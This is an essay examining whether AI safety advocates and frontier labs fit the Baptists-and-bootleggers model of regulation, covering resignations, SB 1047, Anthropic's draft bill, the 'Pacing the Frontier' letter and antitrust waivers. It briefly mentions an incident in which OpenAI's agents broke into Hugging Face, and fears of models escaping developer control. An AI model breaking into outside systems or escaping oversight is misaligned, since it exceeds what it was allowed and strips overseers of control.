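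He did keep his shares in OpenAI. If warnings of extinction make AI companies more valuable, as critics who call them advertising suppose, his thread might have raised the value of those shares. But he had called OpenAI irresponsible and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would be an odd way to try to raise the share price. He also gained attention, with over 115 million views by the next day, and some people want attention more than money. His sacrifice doesn't prove that he was sincere, but sincerity explains it better than the alternatives do.

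Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), publicly supported Coxon the next day. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 percent. He thought the risk from present models was low but said he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising highly capable AI, also recommended Coxon's thread, writing in a personal capacity.

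Hubinger kept his job, so he did not make Coxon's sacrifice. The best evidence of his sincerity is his admission that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to have one, which a company would be unlikely to advertise. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls Hubinger's statement unprompted, but that is probably wrong, given press reports that Hubinger and Coxon had coordinated their timing. The coordination makes Hubinger a less independent witness, but it is no reason to think he was pretending.

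Coxon himself asked why these people are still building AI if they truly believe it is dangerous. He answered that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but think they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. Stanciuc describes this as "not hypocrisy but a trap". Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but Stanciuc stresses that he never called it fake.

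That state of mind seems perfectly possible, but it is also convenient for people who work at an AI company. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pressing ahead. People can sincerely hold a belief partly because it suits them. Coxon's testimony helps OpenAI much less, since he said that many people there "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Nothing in his thread rules out the possibility that a particular OpenAI executive exaggerates his fears in public.

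### What the meatpackers gained

Coxon and Hubinger have given a good answer, at least for themselves, to the charge that people in AI safety are "paid to be doomers". They have not answered the Baptists-and-bootleggers model, because its Baptists are normally sincere. If anything, Coxon's sacrifice would make him more useful to a bootlegger. Legislators are more likely to listen to a man who gave up his shares than to a lobbyist, so his resignation would improve the chances of a company that wanted a rule to burden its rivals.

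Malone News interprets the resignation in much this way. It argues that politicians and companies already had their proposals ready and that "what Coxon supplied was the opening". It points to an essay that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, published the day after Coxon's thread. Lehane called for mandatory national regulation and wrote that the "policy window" was open and that "we intend to use it". If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI saw a political opportunity just as Coxon was accusing it of gambling with people's lives. Coxon could still have been sincere, and the essay doesn't show whether the rules OpenAI wanted would have increased its profits.

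The same article draws a comparison with Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* (1906), which he wrote about the suffering of workers in Chicago's meatpacking industry. Readers were more disturbed by what he said about the meat, and Congress passed a meat inspection law within months. The large packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them sell to European countries that had restricted American meat. They objected mainly to paying for inspection, which the Treasury continued to fund. The economist Patrick Newman, whom Malone News cites, argues that the law also extended compliance costs to the packers' smaller competitors.

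If Newman is right, the packers profited from a book that attacked them. Sinclair wanted sympathy for the workers and had not campaigned for the rule that helped the packers. A historian who disagreed with Newman would have to look at what inspection cost large and small firms, because proof of Sinclair's sincerity, from his diaries for example, would not settle whether the packers profited.

### When the labs oppose the bill

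Advocates who deny colluding with the labs often mention SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million, and let the state sue them if they didn't. The Nation (2024) reported that the state Senate passed the bill almost unopposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

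Many opponents of SB 1047 said the bill was a disguised attempt at regulatory capture by the big AI companies. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, replies in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* that OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed it. Elon Musk's xAI supported it. Anthropic hesitated over an earlier version and came out in favor after the bill's authors took its feedback into account.

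This is a good reply to a charge of conspiracy with OpenAI, Meta or Google, because companies that had secretly agreed with advocates to pass a bill would not normally lobby against it. Someone could claim that their opposition was staged, but would need evidence. The reply does not help an advocate accused of plotting with xAI or Anthropic.

SB 1047 also bears on the model, because the companies that opposed it weren't bootleggers for it. Their opposition is evidence that they expected to lose from the bill, since firms seldom spend money fighting laws that would make them richer. They might have expected to lose because a law that makes it easier to sue AI developers is a particular danger to those with the most money, whereas a licensing system can keep competitors out.

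The opposition of three labs does not prove that no lab stood to gain from SB 1047, since the bootlegger may be a different firm. Many utilities opposed the scrubber rule of 1977, and eastern coal producers still gained from it. Anthropic's feedback might have made the bill more workable, more comfortable for Anthropic, or both, and a critic would have to read the amendments to find out.

The other difficulty with the answer "the labs lobbied against us" is that it applies only to a particular bill. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but by September 2026 it was asking for mandatory national rules. An advocate can't use the earlier opposition to show that OpenAI would gain nothing from the later proposals.

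The opponents of SB 1047 had interests too. In June 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, asked whether the bill would mean "the end of the Californian technology industry". LeCun may well have believed that it would, and Meta stood to avoid some legal risk if the bill failed. Whether he was sincere is a separate question from whether Meta stood to benefit, and the same distinction applies to people who warn about extinction.

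### A price worth paying

Some supporters of regulation accept that companies will profit from it. One of them commented on a post in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter by the AI policy analyst Dean Ball, about how such regulation might work out politically. The reader, who supported SB 1047, said of Ball's scenario, "I already expected regulatory capture." The reader agreed that if no catastrophe was ever coming, bills like SB 1047 would make the world worse by slowing useful technology, but considered that a reasonable tradeoff for protection against catastrophe.

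This position is consistent. Someone who thinks their house might burn down can buy insurance knowing that the insurer will profit. But the comparison also shows a weakness, because people who buy insurance usually know what the policy covers, while companies that profit from a regulation may have helped decide how much protection it gives.

Suppose a rule does 20 units of harm to the public through higher prices and slower progress, and part of that becomes profit for the big labs. The rule also lowers by five percentage points the chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 units of harm, an expected benefit of 50. The public is better off by 30, so it would be silly to reject the rule because the labs profit from it. Now suppose the labs' lawyers get a clause into the law that makes it only a third as effective. The expected benefit falls to about 17, which is less than the harm the rule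 does. The reader who expected regulatory capture may still be right about SB 1047, but would need some idea of how much protection would be left to know that.

People who care about safety have their own reasons to worry about bootleggers. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences AI policy. By their definition, a rule is captured only if it harms the public as well as benefiting a company. Their list of goals that capture could damage starts with safety and also includes innovation, so people worried about extinction or about startups could both use their work.

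A dispute in mid-2026 shows how hard it can be to agree on the terms of a deal. Two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, had presented a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. According to AI policy writer Anton Leicht in *The Flood*, the draft would turn the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law, make them easier to enforce, and give more money to the federal center that tests AI models. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI development, a change the industry had long wanted. The two representatives acted rather like the political broker in Yandle's study of the tobacco settlement.

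Prominent safety groups rejected the draft and called it industry capture. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, paid for advertisements against Trahan. Leicht objects that the campaign didn't mention the draft's safety provisions, although their gains would "unmistakably be real". He admits that he liked the draft, so he isn't neutral. He also thinks the groups had an arguable strategy. They expected a better deal if they waited, and they had allied with unions and child-safety campaigners who would never have given up state laws for rules about frontier AI.

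Leicht and the safety groups agree that the industry would have gained from the draft, but they disagree about whether the draft offered enough in return. The groups may have been right to refuse, but they could not show that just by calling the draft capture, just as opponents of SB 1047 could not refute that bill with the same label. The blogger thezvi made a stronger argument against Anthropic's draft bill because he identified which provisions were weaker than those of a rival bill.

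Anyone who accepts the model also has to ask who would profit from the alternatives. The R Street Institute, which uses the model to argue against current proposals for AI regulation, prefers private arrangements such as standards bodies, insurance and ratings. It argues that a private body with bad rules would lose customers to its competitors, and so would be harder for companies to capture. This is plausible for harms to customers but less so for harms to other people, because a lab and its customers might both be happy with a lenient standard. One of the institute's examples of self-governance is the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016. A safety advocate could reasonably ask why large companies would have less influence over that kind of body than over a government agency.

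### Have the defenders misread the model?

Hinton and Coxon were both answering accusations about honesty, which don't come from Yandle. Hinton was replying to a man who had used the word "lying", and Coxon was rejecting the idea that the warnings are a marketing stunt. It made sense for them to respond with evidence that they were sincere. Someone who knows Yandle's work might complain that safety advocates miss the point by protesting their sincerity when told that a company will profit from their campaign, but that complaint doesn't fit these two replies very well.

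Andreessen's essay needs a longer answer because he makes two kinds of argument. An advocate can answer "paid to be doomers" by explaining her beliefs and her pay. But to answer his claim that bootleggers exploit even Baptists who are genuine and right, she has to discuss which companies would gain from the rules she supports, and whether the rules would still do enough good.

An advocate who defended her sincerity against the R Street Institute would be misreading its position. The institute had already called many safety advocates "undoubtedly sincere", and describing how much she worries about AI would not answer its argument about compliance costs.

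Few people on either side of the AI debate have pointed out the confusion in print. The R Street Institute comes closest among the critics, although it blurs its point by saying that companies "partner with" advocates. LeCun made a narrower correction in 2023. He first remarked that "at least *one* Big Tech company", meaning Meta, was not lying about existential risk, which suggested that others were. He then wrote, "Lying is a big word that I haven't used," and said that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried", though he thought they were wrong. This separates whether they are honest from whether AI is dangerous, but LeCun said nothing there about how honest people might help a company to profit.

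Air Street Press' *California’s AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, a newsletter article from an investment firm critical of safety legislation, lists regulatory capture among its own side's "loser arguments", meaning ones that are overstated or unlikely to persuade their audience. But it also says that capture is real and that "bad faith actors" stoke panic about AI to raise funds or make money. So the article mostly gives tactical advice, and it doesn't separate the accusation of capture from the accusation of bad faith.

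The clearest correction from the safety side may be the comment on Hyperdimensional, though it is only one reader's view. The commenter had expected regulatory capture all along and wondered whom an argument about it was "supposed to convince". Perhaps advocates prefer to talk about sincerity because they already know what they believe, whereas working out who would profit from a 300-page bill could take weeks.

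## Advocates who are paid by, work for or act with AI companies

Some advocates would themselves profit from a bill they support, unlike the minister in Yandle's town, who doesn't draw a salary from the bootlegger or own part of the still. The head of a frontier lab can warn about extinction while holding shares that a new law might make more valuable. A nonprofit that evaluates a lab's models can get some of its money from a foundation that one of the lab's investors set up. Most of these ties are public, but what we can infer from them about anyone's honesty varies from tie to tie.

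### Donors with a stake in a lab

Much of the money for AI safety groups comes from a few donors, and two of them were early investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, led the company's first funding round of $124 million in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which has long been one of the field's largest funders. Anthropic named both men as investors when it announced the round.

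The American Conservative also links METR to Anthropic. METR investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but according to the magazine, Open Philanthropy provides part of its funding. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

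Open Philanthropy disclosed some of this in 2017, when it announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI. It said that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario, who worked at OpenAI at the time.

These ties are close enough that a reader might want a second opinion on METR's evaluations of Anthropic. But they don't show that a donor told METR what to conclude, and people hiding an arrangement would not normally announce the engagement. This evidence gives very little support to a charge of conspiracy.

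A salary is also weak evidence that someone doesn't believe what she says. Churches pay their ministers, and few people conclude that they don't believe in God. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone is more likely than other people to apply for a job preventing it, so the belief often comes before the pay. Andreessen's phrase "paid to be doomers" suggests that the pay came first. Judging advocates by who pays them, as he does, would also disqualify many opponents of regulation, including Andreessen, who earns his living from startups, and LeCun during his years at Meta.

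Pay can distort what a field believes even if nobody in it lies. In an invented example, a foundation funds 100 researchers, half of whom conclude that AI is very dangerous and half that it isn't. The foundation renews 90 percent of the grants in the worried half and 30 percent in the other, perhaps because worried researchers propose work that seems more urgent. Of the 60 researchers who remain, 45 are worried. A survey would find that three-quarters of them are alarmed, although nobody has changed their mind or said anything they didn't believe. This is a reason to give less weight to a head count of experts, but not to think that any of the 45 is pretending.

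Pay can bias an individual too. A researcher who has worked in AI safety for ten years might lose her job and many of her friends if she decided that the danger was small. She may therefore read opposing arguments less carefully than she should, without noticing.

Money from a lab would probably bias people in the other direction. An evaluator that depends on a lab's fees wants the lab to renew the contract, so it has a reason to find the lab's models safe. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Anyone worried that money affects judgment has at least as much reason to worry about that contract as about a foundation's grant to METR.

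### Self-interested Baptists

Public-choice economists assume that people in politics pursue their own interests, as they do in markets. Todd Zywicki, a law professor in this tradition, noticed that people who used Yandle's model examined the bootleggers' motives but took the Baptists' for granted. In an article on environmental groups titled "Baptists?", he asked how such groups would behave if they really served the public interest. He thought they would want policy to follow the best available science, would compromise when environmental protection conflicted with other goals, and would welcome cheaper ways to achieve the same protection. He concluded that their conduct fitted self-interest better in all three respects.

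Zywicki's tests are good for checking whether a group reliably judges the public interest, but poor at detecting whether it believes what it says. A devout environmentalist may refuse to compromise because she thinks pollution is wrong at any price. The safety groups that rejected the Great American AI Act in 2026 might have feared losing supporters if they settled or expected a better law if they waited, and we can't tell which from their refusal. The tests therefore give us reason to check advocates' claims about costs and science, but very little reason to call the advocates liars.

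The Sierra Club, which had supported scrubbers in the 1970s, accepted more than $25 million from the natural gas industry between 2007 and 2010, mostly from Aubrey McClendon, the head of the gas company Chesapeake Energy. The money helped pay for the Club's campaign against coal-fired power plants, which compete with plants that burn gas. The Club did not tell the public who the donor was. Its new executive director, Michael Brune, ended the arrangement in 2010 and turned down a further $30 million. *Time* reported the donations in February 2012, and *Bootleggers and Baptists in the Garden of Good and Evil* (Shamoun and Yandle, 2016) lists the magazine's report among its references.

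Shogren modeled this kind of subsidy from bootlegger to Baptist. The Club had objected to pollution from coal for decades, so the gifts don't suggest that it was pretending. They do give some support to a charge of conspiracy, because a firm was quietly paying an advocacy group to campaign against the firm's competitors. A critic would still need to show that the firm and the Club had agreed on what to ask for. The gifts may also have made the Club's leaders slower to criticize gas while some of its local chapters were fighting gas drilling. A member of one of those chapters could reasonably feel deceived, even if everything the Club had told her about coal was true.

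Andreessen, Sacks and Townhall have not produced evidence of a secret payment of this kind from a frontier lab to a safety group. Townhall cites grants from shared donors, but the funders or recipients had already made most of those grants public.

### Shares in Anthropic

People who work at the labs have a much larger stake than most grant recipients. Hot Air reports that Anthropic has sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. At that price, an employee who owns 0.001% of the company has shares worth $15 million. She may sincerely fear what Anthropic is building, and she also has a financial interest in how a new law would affect the company.

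After Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti considered whether the fear was real. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, he concludes that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei "aren't faking it" (Albergotti, 2025). This is one journalist's impression, though he has spent years listening to companies. He also quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agrees that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried and thinks this makes the company's mission hypocritical. Shapira argues that worried people who build AI anyway make the problem look manageable and encourage everyone else to build it. Evidence that the employees are sincere wouldn't answer his argument, because he already accepts that they are.

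We can't always say whether someone like Amodei is a Baptist or a bootlegger. The model defines the two roles by their reasons for supporting a rule, and Amodei may have both reasons, each sufficient on its own. If he would back compulsory testing of AI models out of fear even if it cost him money, and would back it for the money even if he weren't afraid, he has no single real motive for a critic to find. We can tell the motives apart only when they would lead him to do different things.

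### What Anthropic asked for in private

Anthropic faced a choice of this kind in 2026. In June Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. But strict state laws are a nuisance to Anthropic as well as to its rivals. If it cared mainly about profit, it would want Congress to override them with a mild federal law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that Congress should override state laws only if the federal law was "at least as strong as" the company's own proposed framework.

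In October Politico reported on the draft bill that thezvi attacked, which Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress. Under the terms described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to stop the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The state laws it would override include California's.

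Anthropic's spokesperson said that the bill reflected the company's published framework. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, write that the bill went beyond what Anthropic had advocated in public. They add that people used to lobbyists from big technology companies found the tactic "rather unremarkable". If the bill did go further, that is evidence that the company's commercial interests shaped its policy. A company has more reason to ask for the rules it wants in private, since it may ask for strict rules in public partly to be admired for it.

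Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, offered a more innocent explanation. He said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company would like. He also said that some members of Congress would vote only for a law that limited regulation by the states. He promised to rewrite the part on state law.

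The blogger Zvi (thezvi) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that others assume people who circulate a bill are stating what they want, so Anthropic seemed content with a compromise before anyone had bargained with it. This is a good point about negotiation, and it counts against the company's judgment or its priorities, but it doesn't show that Cimino or Amodei is only pretending to be afraid.

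On November 30, in a second essay on pacing, Amodei listed five principles for legislation. According to Hot Air's summary, one of them would let the government stop a lab from training, internally using or releasing a dangerous model. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei presents the principles as a minimum and opposes broad limits on state law. Such a law could cost Anthropic a great deal. If the company's lobbyists push for one in private, that will be much better evidence of its motives than the essay.

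Amodei also writes that "at many points we have given up revenue" or part of the company's lead for its mission. Zvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes gives something up to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that it has sometimes had little choice. This mixed assessment seems fair.

Employees who write about policy may spend less time on proposals that would hurt the company, without being told to, because they want to keep their jobs, shares and influence. Coxon settled the question of motive by resigning before the shares arrived, but few employees will do that. Still, a lab employee who names her employer when she speaks is not hiding whom she works for, so her job does not support a charge of conspiracy.

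### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of several competing labs published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon take over much of AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the American government to back an international project to build the tools and institutions needed to control the speed of automated AI development. Zvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

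The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of its signers, said "they don't want a pause", according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They wanted the option to pause later, with support from somebody outside the companies.

The list of signatories that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on the first day has 1,134 entries. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By the next day the total was 1,224, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the letter as companies. Zvi quotes Andrew Trask, who used LinkedIn to estimate the size of each workforce and found that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's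 and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Most employees had not signed, though some may not have heard about the letter in time.

This was an explicit coalition, since the people involved were in contact, agreed on a text and published it. Although 267 of them signed anonymously, the public could still see that employees of rival labs were acting together.

The next day, Sam Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of the statement by "employees of frontier AI companies", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. An employer's involvement makes the letter less independent than it looked, but Altman was hardly keeping OpenAI's role secret.

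The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects the main objections to the letter. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that Amodei and the others "could just stop". Other critics thought the big labs were trying to keep competitors out, which the article calls "a charge, not a proven motive". On Sinofsky's point, the letter says that competition would make a company lose too much if it slowed down alone. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both cooperated than if neither did. A frightened lab would therefore want an agreement, but so would a lab that wanted to spend less on training without falling behind, so we can't tell from the letter's text which motive was behind it.

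The Meta signatures are better evidence of sincere worry than the Anthropic ones. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company, complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta employees who signed under their own names were disagreeing with their boss, so they had less to gain by pretending to be worried than Anthropic employees, who were agreeing with theirs.

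Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the race toward superintelligence, complained instead that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. Zvi agrees that the letter was deliberately vague, so that people with different fears could sign. If so, some signatories understated their fears, as Coxon later said his colleagues did when they spoke to the press.

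### The antitrust waiver

Six weeks later, in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed that outside evaluators should work inside every frontier lab, with much the same access as employees. He also proposed that labs in democratic countries should coordinate, with an antitrust waiver so that they could discuss limits on how fast they improve their models. He wanted governments to seek agreements with China as well. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains that these would come in four stages, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

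He needed one because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. It adds that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

Good motives may not protect advocates from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that this was no defense, so it didn't need to decide whether the engineers were sincere.

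American law treats joint requests to the government much more leniently. In a case decided in 1961, railroads had campaigned together for laws that would hurt their competitors, the trucking companies. Their publicity firm had passed off its own material as the spontaneous views of ordinary citizens and civic groups. The Supreme Court disapproved of the deception but found no antitrust violation in it. So the labs face fairly little antitrust risk when they ask Congress for rules, as their employees did in July, but much more if they agree among themselves to slow down.

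The consumers who sued four AI companies in September allege that the companies have already coordinated a slowdown, and they are seeking triple damages and an order to stop. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports that the alleged slowdown may have harmed people who pay for the companies' products. According to Stan, the complaint relies heavily on the order of events. Amodei said the labs would need a waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the labs had been working together for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies asked about a waiver because they knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one proves intent. But a company that merely wanted to obey the law would also have asked about a waiver.

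Lehane's statement is the best evidence that anything was hidden. It indicates that the labs were talking several weeks before mid-September, which was probably before Amodei's essay and so before the public was told. The talks were not much of a surprise, since OpenAI had said in July that it hoped to work "alongside other labs". Their subject matters more, because sharing a method for testing models would be ordinary safety work, but agreeing on a schedule for training them could be illegal.

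Legislators, regulators and some smaller technology companies wondered whether the requested antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a "ruse" and suggest a way to organize safety talks in the meantime.

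There are innocent reasons to want legal protection. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026. Officials might still hesitate to grant protection, according to the article, because a lab that helps set a safety standard can influence when a competitor's model is allowed to reach the market.

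How broad an antitrust exemption a lab seeks could help to show its motives. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety, but Law360 describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks that labs already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests, and he describes several existing routes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). If he is right, a lab that wanted only to make AI safer could use those routes and ask for little more, so a lab that insisted on a broad exemption would have to explain what else it wanted to discuss.

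### What a conspiracy charge would need

A critic trying to show that a safety group and a frontier lab had conspired could start with evidence of an undisclosed payment for a campaign, as in the Sierra Club case, or emails in which the two agreed on the text of a bill that the group then presented as its own work. Evidence that the lab secretly told the group what to say and when would be stronger, and would resemble what the railroads' publicity firm did.

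The fight over Anthropic's draft bill is some evidence that the company doesn't secretly direct AI safety advocates. Anthropic showed the draft privately to legislators, and prominent safety advocates attacked it once it leaked. A front group for Anthropic would probably have defended the draft or at least kept quiet. The attacks don't rule out that Anthropic directs some groups, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that it runs the whole movement.

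OpenAI has gone further than most critics in looking for hidden dealings. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company, its lawyers subpoenaed evidence from nonprofits that had criticized it. They seem to have suspected that Musk or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was behind the criticism. At least seven groups received subpoenas, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. Six had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief.

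The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyers demanded that the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, hand over its documents about OpenAI's structure and disclose every source of its funding, including the dates and amounts of donations. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the lawyers wanted all his communications with journalists, legislators, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Encode, another nonprofit, said OpenAI had asked for private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported.

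OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know who had paid for its new critics' campaigns and whether they had coordinated with Musk. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The groups called the subpoenas intimidation. Questions about Musk's money were relevant to his lawsuit, but it is harder to see why OpenAI needed a nonprofit's correspondence about a state bill.

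OpenAI does not appear to have published anything from these subpoenas to show that Musk or Meta paid for or directed the groups. One of its lawyers, Ann O'Leary, said that the groups kept dodging the question of "who is really funding them", which suggests that she did not know. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gets conspiracy brained, sues nonprofits*, citing a report in the San Francisco Standard, says that the documents OpenAI wanted from Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, do not exist. The groups deny taking Musk's money. Their denials are not proof, and people can contest a subpoena, so an empty result would not rule out every hidden tie. But the lack of published evidence still matters, because OpenAI had the money, lawyers and motive to look for it.

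Calvin said that OpenAI's leaders seemed unable to believe that Encode's staff "just, like, actually care about this" (The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*). Johnston complained that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of the publicity (*OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*). He also said that OpenAI could have asked him whether Musk was funding him, and that he would have answered, "man I wish".

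## What the model implies for a sincere safety advocate

Some company could profit from a law that Tyler Johnston and Nathan Calvin campaign for, even if both are telling the truth and no rival of OpenAI pays or directs their groups. A sincere advocate who accepts the Baptists-and-bootleggers model therefore has reason to worry about her law's effects, even if she has no reason to doubt her motives.

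### Good faith and fine print

A firm can profit from a safety campaign even when the advocate is sincere, because the firm's gain depends on what the law requires. Art Carden gives an example from Alabama in his Independent Institute review. A survey of research on occupational licensing had argued that licensing keeps newcomers out of a profession and raises the incomes of existing members. Professional associations told the media that licensing was about safety. Carden answers that even if they want licensing "solely for the public interest", it still stifles competition.

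The danger is usually more in a rule's details than in its aim. Most people would like AI companies to show that their models are safe, but a law also has to define a model, specify which companies it covers and decide who checks their work. In a passage quoted by Carolina Journal, Smith and Yandle write that "the fuzzier the ends of a reform campaign", the more easily bootleggers can supply "their desired fine print". The Cato Institute article adds that Baptists tend to care more about "noble intentions than legislative details". That is too sweeping for AI, since Secure AI, a nonprofit that wants more regulation, was among those whose requests shaped the amendments to an Illinois bill, according to CNHI's May 2026 news story *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

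A bill can also lose a detail while keeping its aim. New York's legislature at first included an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, its law on frontier AI. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that negotiators quietly removed the requirement after months of talks in which industry had heavy influence. An advocate who had promised her members outside auditors then had to decide whether the rest of the act was worth defending.

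That kind of decision gets harder as a law ages. Suppose a law covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, and engineers then learn to build equally dangerous models with less. The law then doesn't cover some of the models its supporters feared. The big labs have already paid for compliance departments and may prefer the old law to a stricter replacement. The advocate may want to keep it too, because her donors count it as a victory and she fears legislators would weaken it if they reopened it. She may be right about the legislators, but she could spend years defending a law that no longer does much about the danger that first worried her.

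Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, a working paper that draws on her time in government, similarly observes that companies generally favor less regulation, but coalitions of bootleggers and Baptists often resist the removal of particular rules. A bootlegger may also stop wanting a rule while the Baptist is still defending it. Yandle pointed out in 1983 that new technology had made AT&T's regulated telephone monopoly less attractive to the company than the markets that regulation kept it out of.

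### What a firm's profit does not prove

A company that makes smoke alarms would profit from a law requiring one in every apartment, but we can't use that profit to estimate how often apartments catch fire. Similarly, we can't use Anthropic's share price to judge whether an AI system could escape its developer's control. If firms will back any warning that makes them money, whether or not it is true, their support isn't evidence for or against it.

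The profit does not make the advocate a dupe either. A dupe is someone who was deceived into doing what she would otherwise have refused to do. The commenter on Hyperdimensional who expected regulatory capture and supported SB 1047 anyway was not a dupe, and neither were the environmental lawyers of 1977 who knew what eastern coal producers would gain. An advocate who has never wondered who will profit may be careless, but a critic who calls her a dupe should show that somebody misled her and that she would have opposed the rule, or at least the relevant clause, if she had known.

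Yandle's reasoning also leaves open whether a rule that some bootlegger wanted does more harm than good. In the part of his 1983 article that treats regulation as a market, he supposes for the sake of argument that each rule is worth at least what its supporters spent to get it. He declines to assume that it is worth more than its total cost to winners, losers and regulators, but he doesn't assume that it is worth less either.

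### Where a claim comes from

The genetic fallacy is judging whether a claim is true only by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. A dream is a poor source of chemistry, but benzene does have a ring structure, and chemists could establish that without considering the dream.

A critic commits the same fallacy if he concludes that AI isn't dangerous because the person warning him about it has a grant. If that person has given him an argument or a test he can repeat, he can check it, and its merit doesn't depend on who offered it.

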